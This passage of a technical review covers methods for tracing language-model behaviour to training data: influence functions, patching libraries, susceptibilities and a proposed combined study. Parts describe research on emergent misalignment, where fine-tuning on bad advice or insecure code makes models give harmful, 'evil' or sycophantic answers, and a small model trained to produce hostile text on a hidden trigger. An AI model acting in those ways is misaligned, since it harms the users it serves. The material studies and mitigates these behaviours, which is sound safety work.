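BM25 does well on reflexives, probably because the two sentences differ in only one word, so contrasting them leaves a search for "himself". For facts, contrasting hurts BM25 because it removes "Paris" and leaves only "France" to search for. K-FAC was the best influence method for grammar, and TrackStar was the best for facts.

The percentages for facts are low but far above chance. If 100 of 5 million sentences name both Paris and France, a random sentence has a 0.002% chance of being one of them. Ranking by the contrast requires a minimal pair and knowledge of the right answer, which someone investigating a model's output may not have. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but not for reflexives or negative polarity.

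Many sentences counted as misses were still related to the query. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For facts, 66% of the top ten examples in the Wikipedia model named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. In another count, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to their scaling of all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

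To remove a fact, the researchers removed the sentences that named both of its entities. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that entity was very common. Retraining therefore showed that the removed sentences mattered as a group. Only sentences with both entities counted as hits, but retraining didn't show that those were responsible. We can't conclude that the sentences with one entity were the wrong ones.

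The evidence that the removed sentences taught the facts is also weaker than for grammar. The full Wikipedia model was correct on about 660 (20.5%) of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus. The new model, trained without the removed sentences, failed on only 261 of those 660, and it was correct on about 158 facts that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one answer can help a competing one. Chance may also have contributed, because they trained each model once and the two models saw the data in different orders. If so, some of the 261 failures could also be due to chance, and the test of influence on facts used only those failures.

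These results come from small models of one architecture and a single seed. The chosen properties also plausibly depend on particular sentences, which should make them easier to trace than a more diffuse behaviour.

### Removing what influence selects

Dai and colleagues instead retrained without the most influential sentences that didn't directly contain a phenomenon. They compared this with random removal and with removing the same number of sentences that resembled the queries or that directly contained the phenomenon.

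Removing the influential sentences generally lowered accuracy more than removing those chosen by BM25. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, it also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 direct examples. This shows that sentences which neither contain the phenomenon nor closely match the query's words can matter a great deal. It isn't evidence that the model learns less from direct examples, because the ones removed were a random sample and the model could still learn the phenomenon from the rest.

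Most of the influential sentences shared some structure with the query. One phenomenon requires the model to choose "themselves" over "itself" after a subject that contains a relative clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch". One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the reflexive and its subject but no relative clause. In the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could compare structure, the influential sentences met a median of 4.7 times as many of the phenomenon's structural conditions as random sentences did. The removals reduced performance most on phenomena that the models had barely learned. For those, the drop may partly reflect changes in how the models handle the test's sentence templates.

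Li and colleagues give three reasons for their poor results on large language models. The inverse Hessian is hard to approximate at that size, fine-tuning may not have converged, and changing the parameters doesn't necessarily change the model's behaviour. An exact Hessian would not solve the last problem. An influence score accounts for how a parameter change affects the chosen query, but the loss on one response may be a poor measure of a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests.

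The list of influential examples also depends on the attribution method. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or word overlap. Rankings from different families had little in common, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth removed no data, so their results don't show which family was right.

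Schoenegger and Roth add that two methods with a low rank correlation can still agree on which of two documents matters more. They tested this by using one method's scores to predict the other's choices. But they fitted a separate classifier for each query, and each classifier can reverse the order, so accurate predictions are weak evidence of agreement. For example, if one method ranks three documents A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, the classifier can predict every choice correctly even though the methods disagree on all of them.

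### Tracing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a natural test for attribution because the training examples and the resulting behaviour can look very different. Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to it in *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*. They built the query from a language model's judgements of the fine-tuned model's answers, then removed the most influential examples and retrained.

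In one study, removing training examples chosen by influence reduced misalignment about as much as removing those flagged by WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. Quirke and colleagues, some of whom worked on the study, say that choosing by influence sometimes did better. Epifano (2026) notes in *Correct, Don't Delete* that the study tested only the top and bottom of the influence ranking.

A follow-up by members of the same group, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), fills this gap. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad advice. They built the query from ten answers to each test question, weighting each answer by its score minus the average score for that question. With only two answers, scoring 8 and 2, the weights would be +3 and −3, so whatever the answers have in common tends to cancel. The loss on a response can pick up its generic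 features, and *Concept Influence* (2026) addresses the same difficulty by using a trait such as "evil" as the query. It also checked its rankings by retraining.

These are the results for career advice after removing 20% of the examples, averaged over 12 training runs:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
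| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered the rate by only 5 points, probably because all of the examples contained bad advice and the remaining 80% could still misalign the model. Paulo and colleagues also divided the ranking into ten groups and trained on one group at a time. Compared with random examples, the most influential group raised the rate by about 20 points and the least influential lowered it by about 20. The groups in between followed the predicted order fairly well, so the ranking was informative throughout.

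Another test distinguished recognising harmful examples from finding influential ones. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, got a less favourable result. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, then removed half of the mixture:

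| Method of choosing 6,000 examples | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

With 800 answers per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random removal is only about one standard error. The two studies used different advice, test questions and judges, so it is hard to say why EK-FAC did so much better in one than in the other. When the harmful examples are easy to recognise, having a language model read through the data is the more dependable way to find them.

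In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee studied seven broader behaviours that OLMo 3 acquires in fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained such wording, but removing the 10% that any of their methods ranked highest didn't reduce that behaviour. For every behaviour except refusing harmful requests, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal.

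This doesn't necessarily mean that every attribution method failed, because there may have been no small group of responsible documents to find. Training only on coding problems produced many of the same behaviours, so Rosser and Lee suspect that the model already had them and that almost any assistant-style data brings them out.

A small effect from deleting examples also doesn't mean that they are unimportant. Epifano deleted a random quarter of the bad medical advice in a fine-tuning mixture, and the misalignment rate went from 28.5% to 26.8%, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. Replacing the same examples with correct answers to the same questions lowered the rate to 19.5%. Both interventions remove bad advice, but replacement also adds good advice that counteracts the bad advice that remains.

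### Checks that turn a ranking into causal evidence

The essential check is to remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same number at random. In Rosser and Lee's mixture, removing the examples ranked highest by EK-FAC lowered misalignment by 6.6 points, while random removal lowered it by 4.8. Without the random control, we would have attributed the whole drop to the influence ranking, when most of it came from reducing the amount of bad advice. Dai and colleagues also matched the random sentences for length and word frequency, since the scores might be higher for sentences that are long or contain rare words.

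Comparing the influence rankings with those from BM25, a classifier or a language model judge shows whether influence found anything that a simpler search would have missed. Removing the lowest-ranked examples is also a useful check, as this should strengthen the behaviour, or at least reduce it less than removing the highest-ranked examples does.

The retrained model should also be tested on queries that weren't used to build the ranking, because the highly ranked examples may matter only for the queries that were. Dai and colleagues kept separate sentence pairs for testing. Paulo and colleagues found the same pattern when they built the ranking from only half of their questions.

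Measuring other behaviours also helps to avoid mistaking a bad training run for an effect of removing documents. In one of Rosser and Lee's runs, removing the documents a probe had selected seemed to stop the model from citing ethical frameworks. But the model scored like the version before fine-tuning on every other behaviour too, so the fine-tuning had probably gone badly. Training several times per condition makes bad runs easier to spot.

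Adding the examples back is a further test. When Rosser and Lee added the documents most associated with refusal to the coding-only training data, refusal returned. Together with the removal result, this is good evidence that the model learns to refuse from those documents, although they were identified using a probe and a language model, not influence functions.

Even a ranking that passes these checks may apply only to the model that produced it. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores usually changed misalignment less than filtering it with OLMo's own scores.

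## Software, and studies that link training data to components

Patching software has to read and overwrite activations, while influence software has to compute gradients for many training examples. Researchers therefore mostly use separate libraries for the two methods, even when one study combines them.

### Libraries for patching

PyTorch, the framework behind most current language models, lets users attach a function called a hook to any module of a network. The hook runs whenever the module produces an output. If the hook returns a different value, the rest of the network receives that value instead. To patch a component, a researcher stores its output from one run, then attaches a hook that returns the stored output during a second run.

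TransformerLens, which Nanda started, was built to load a model's published parameters into its own transformer code. This code has a named hook point at each intermediate step, including the output of every head, so the same patching script can run on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and many other language models. But someone has to add each new architecture, and the copy may differ slightly from the original. By default, the library also simplifies some parameters, for example by merging LayerNorm's scaling factors into the next matrix. This preserves the predictions but changes some activations, so a direction found in the original model may not work in the copy. Recent versions can also wrap a model's original code.

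nnsight wraps existing PyTorch models. Inside a block of code called a trace, the user assigns a new value to a module's output, and the library makes the replacement when the forward pass reaches that module. It can also run experiments remotely on models too large for the user's own machine. pyvene is another wrapper for PyTorch models. Its users specify the layer, the type of activation and the kind of intervention in a configuration. It can also train an intervention, as distributed alignment search requires.

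A wrapper runs the developers' own code, but that code may not expose each component separately. The usual implementation of GPT-2 small joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into 768 numbers. To patch head 9.9, the researcher must replace only numbers 576 to 639, counting from zero. A simple check for mistakes is to put an activation back into the run it came from, which should change nothing.

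### Libraries for influence

Kronfluence calculates K-FAC and EK-FAC influence scores for PyTorch models and can divide the work among several GPUs. Quirke and colleagues report that it can handle models as large as Llama-3-8B.

*dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a library for comparing attribution methods. The user defines the model, its loss and the query once, and can then switch between influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and other methods. The library includes trained models for its benchmarks, which saves users hundreds of retraining runs. In these benchmarks, influence functions did well on logistic regression, and TRAK was generally the best method for neural networks. But no method did clearly better than chance at predicting the effect of removing one example from a neural network's training data.

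Bergson is the library that Quirke and colleagues used to compare MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar. One of its two ways to score a dataset is to store the training gradients on disk, like TrackStar's index. For GPT-2 small, at two bytes per number, the full gradients for a million texts would take up about 248 terabytes. If Bergson compresses the gradient of each of the 48 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers to 1,024 numbers, the store takes up about 98 gigabytes.

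Bergson can also compute the query gradients first, then go through the training data, scoring each text and keeping only the scores. This needs little storage and no compression, but a new query requires another pass through the data.

Training a LoRA adapter reduces the work further, because Bergson then collects gradients only for the adapter. For a 768 × 768 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 12,288 parameters instead of 589,824. The scores then describe only what the adapter learned. Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* lists several replacements for the Hessian, including K-FAC and EK-FAC, so scores may differ even between studies that use the same library.

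Bergson can validate the scores by retraining models and calculating the linear datamodeling score. For models too large to retrain repeatedly, it tests retrieval rather than influence, by checking whether the scores find texts that logically imply a made-up fact.

| Library | Method | Models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Patching | Supported language models | Same hook names across models |
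| nnsight | Patching | PyTorch models | Can run experiments remotely |
| pyvene | Patching | PyTorch models | Can train interventions |
| Kronfluence | Influence | Up to Llama-3-8B | K-FAC and EK-FAC on several processors |
| dattri | Influence | PyTorch models, with benchmarks up to GPT-2 size | Ready-trained models for comparing methods |
| Bergson | Influence | Hugging Face language models with billions of parameters | Gradient store, on-the-fly scoring, adapters and validation |

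### Using an internal quantity as the query

We can combine the two methods by changing the query. Influence functions work for any differentiable function of the parameters, so the query can be a component's activation, its contribution to a logit, or even a patching effect. The patched and unpatched logit differences both depend on the parameters, so we can differentiate the gap between them and estimate which training texts increased a component's effect on the output. The studies below use simpler internal queries.

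*Concept Influence* uses a direction v in activation space that represents a trait such as "evil". If a(x, θ) is the activation on a test text x, the query and the score are

f_v(x, θ) = v · a(x, θ)

concept influence score of z = ∇f_v(x, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A negative score means that a training example strengthens the trait, because removing the example would lower the activation. The paper's general influence formula has a minus sign that its concept formula lacks, so it is important to check the sign before filtering data.

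The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmful opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or incorrect maths solutions, each mixed with an equal amount of harmless data. They removed the examples with the most or least influence on "evil" or sycophancy, retrained, and had a language model rate the answers. Selecting examples by concept influence changed the traits more predictably than selecting them by ordinary influence functions. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, and training on only the most influential examples gave one about ten times as high.

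Concept influence takes as long as an ordinary influence calculation, but the paper also derives two shortcuts. These are the times for 1,000 examples, without the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian:

| Method | What it calculates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the loss of a test answer | 1,161 s |
| Concept influence | Effect on the activation along v | 1,170 s |
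| Projection difference | v · (activation on the training answer − activation on the model's own answer) | 142 s |
| Vector filter | v · activation on the training answer | 57 s |

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation on a training answer is (2, 1). The vector filter gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the activation on the model's own answer is (1, 0), the projection difference is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. If the model's own answer already has the activation (2, 1), training on the example would change the model little, and the projection difference is 0, but the vector filter still gives 2.

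The derivation of the shortcuts drops the Hessian and assumes that training on an example moves the activation on the test text in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. That assumption is less plausible when the two texts are very different, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the maths solutions. On other data the shortcuts did well, and projection difference was the best method for reducing sycophancy in Qwen after training on opinions or medical advice.

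The vector filter also did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English data raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest raised the instruction score to 67 as well, but raised the evil score only to 0.8.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile text in response to a hidden trigger. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training to find new ones, without using knowledge of the trigger. They then ranked the training data by influence on the new features, which identified the trigger examples with an average precision of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. They checked this result against known labels, not by retraining the model.

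The retraining experiments measured the model's answers, so they support the rankings even if the model doesn't normally use the "evil" direction to produce those answers. Patching that direction would help show whether the model does use it.

### Tracing attention heads to training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the texts that form induction heads and previous token heads. They used Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and chose the heads by their attention patterns, not by patching. For an induction head, they gave the model random sequences that repeat and measured how much the head's output directly raised the logit of the token to be copied. Their score uses only the head's own parameters, marked here by C:

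component score of z = −∇_C f(θ)ᵀ H_C⁻¹ ∇_C L(z, θ)

Because of the minus sign, a high score means that a text strengthens the head. Restricting the calculation to C reduces the computation but leaves out indirect effects. For example, a text could help an induction head by improving the previous token head it relies on, and the score would not include that effect.

In the smallest model, Chen, Luo and Pan scored all 1,024,000 training samples from the 1,000 steps in which the induction head formed. They then retrained the model without the gradients of the 100,000 highest-scoring samples, or with extra copies of those samples. Removing the gradients delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating the samples made it form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. They found the same pattern for both kinds of head in all four models.

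The heads eventually reached similar strength in every condition, although Chen and colleagues describe the selected samples as necessary. An induction head even continued to develop when they ignored a random 95% of the samples while it was forming. The selected samples therefore affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed.

Many of the highest-scoring samples were repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate similar patterns, and added the output to the training data. By the end of the period they studied, the induction score had risen from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. When the patterns were found with the largest model itself, its score rose only to 0.521.

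Removing the influential samples also weakened in-context learning, the ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. Chen and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, though they accept that there could be hidden confounders. Training on repetitive text might develop the heads and other parts of in-context learning separately. Ablating the heads in the retrained models would help distinguish these explanations.

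They also scored training data for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using 384 GPU-hours for the larger model. They didn't retrain either model, so the evidence that the scores identify causes comes only from the small models they did retrain.

### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how a component responds to a small change in the mixture of training data. They sample parameters near the trained model, much as Bayesian influence functions do. For component C, let φ_C be the rise in the loss when only that component's parameters change. The susceptibility is

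χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ_C⟩/dh = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL)

where h is the share of new data and ⟨φ_C⟩ is the average over the sampled parameters. ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data, and nβ controls how strongly the sampling favours parameters with a low loss. For a single token, ΔL is the loss on that token minus the average loss.

Suppose φ_C is 0.1 in one sample and 0.3 in another, and ΔL for a token is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The covariance is 0.03, so the susceptibility is −0.03. Changes to the head that damage the model's general performance also damage its prediction of this token, which suggests that the head helps to predict it, though Baker and colleagues interpret the sign only after subtracting each head's average. If we replace φ_C with the loss on a test example, the formula gives a Bayesian influence score, apart from the sign convention.

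Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters and looked for the main patterns of variation across heads and tokens. The largest pattern was similar for all heads and explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second-largest pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of the known induction circuit from the others and linked them to repeated pairs of tokens. The same separation appeared in all four training runs they examined. The results show an association between heads and data, but Baker and colleagues did not test it by retraining the model on changed data.

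Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, did retrain the model. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the components' averages by about dμ = χ dh. They reverse this to find the smallest data change that should produce a desired dμ:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. To change the induction circuit, this formula gives more or less weight to the tokens that the second pattern had linked to it. Wang and Murfet trained four models at each of four weights. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form. Normal training typically produced one, and a weight of 4 often produced three.

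Removal had a much stronger effect than in the Pythia experiments, perhaps because it lasted for all of training and targeted individual tokens. But induction heads help to predict many of these tokens, so it isn't surprising that removing those tokens from the loss stopped the heads from forming.

Their other experiment is a harder test. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well. One rule requires correct nesting, and the other only requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to choose extra strings that should favour one rule, then trained 100 models on each dataset. Accuracy on strings that distinguish the rules shows how far the models learned nesting:

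| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra strings meant to favour equal counts | 0.004 |
| Extra strings meant to favour nesting | 0.497 |

Retraining showed that both changes affected behaviour in the intended direction, but it did not confirm the predicted mechanism. The strings that favoured nesting were expected to make the equal-count solution more complex, as measured by how tightly the loss constrains the parameters. Instead, they made both solutions simpler, especially the nesting solution.

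More recent work has moved beyond attention heads. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) calculates susceptibilities for the human preference data used to train reward models. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) always measures the loss on some dataset, which makes its method closer to ordinary data attribution.

### Design for a combined study

None of these studies patches a component, retrains the model without the data that seem to have produced it, and then patches again. The following design would do this for a small language model. The hypothesis is that training on texts in which a name recurs causes a small group of attention heads to form, and that these heads lead the model to answer "Mary" in the indirect object task.

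| Step | Control | Result that would count against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure the logit difference on varied prompts | Exchange the two names | The model prefers the same name either way |
| 2. Noise and denoise every head | Patch from prompts with the same names in the same roles | No small group of heads has a larger effect than in the control |
| 3. Patch the chosen heads on new names and sentence templates | Random groups of heads from the same layers | The chosen heads matter no more than the random ones |
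| 4. Score the training texts by influence on the logit difference and on the heads' contribution to it | Scores for an unrelated behaviour, and a keyword search | Texts with recurring names rank no higher than they do for the unrelated behaviour |
| 5. Remove the high-scoring texts with recurring names and retrain with several seeds | Remove random texts of similar length and word frequency | The logit difference falls no further than after random removal |
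| 6. Patch every head in the retrained models | The same patches in the models with random removal | The behaviour weakens, but the heads' effect doesn't |

The last two steps should use different prompts from those used to choose the heads and score the texts. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after retraining is also useful, because removing data may have made the model worse at everything.

Suppose the average logit difference is 2.9 after random removal, and noising the chosen heads lowers it to 1.0, so their effect is 1.9. After targeted removal, the logit difference is 1.5. If noising the heads now lowers it to 1.0, their effect has fallen to 0.5. The behaviour and the heads' effect have then both fallen by 1.4, as the hypothesis predicts. But if noising lowers it to −0.4, the heads' effect is still 1.9, so the missing texts must have affected the behaviour in some other way.

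Even the expected result wouldn't be fully conclusive, because a head's effect also depends on the rest of the network. Denoising the same heads would show whether the change appears in both patching directions. The search in step 6 has to cover every head because the behaviour may move to other heads. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Chen and colleagues saw one head's induction score fall by 0.26 after they changed the data, while other heads seemed to take over its role.

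This kind of study is practical for small models. Chen and colleagues used about 800 GPU-hours for all their training and evaluation. For a much larger model, it would be practical only with fine-tuning data.
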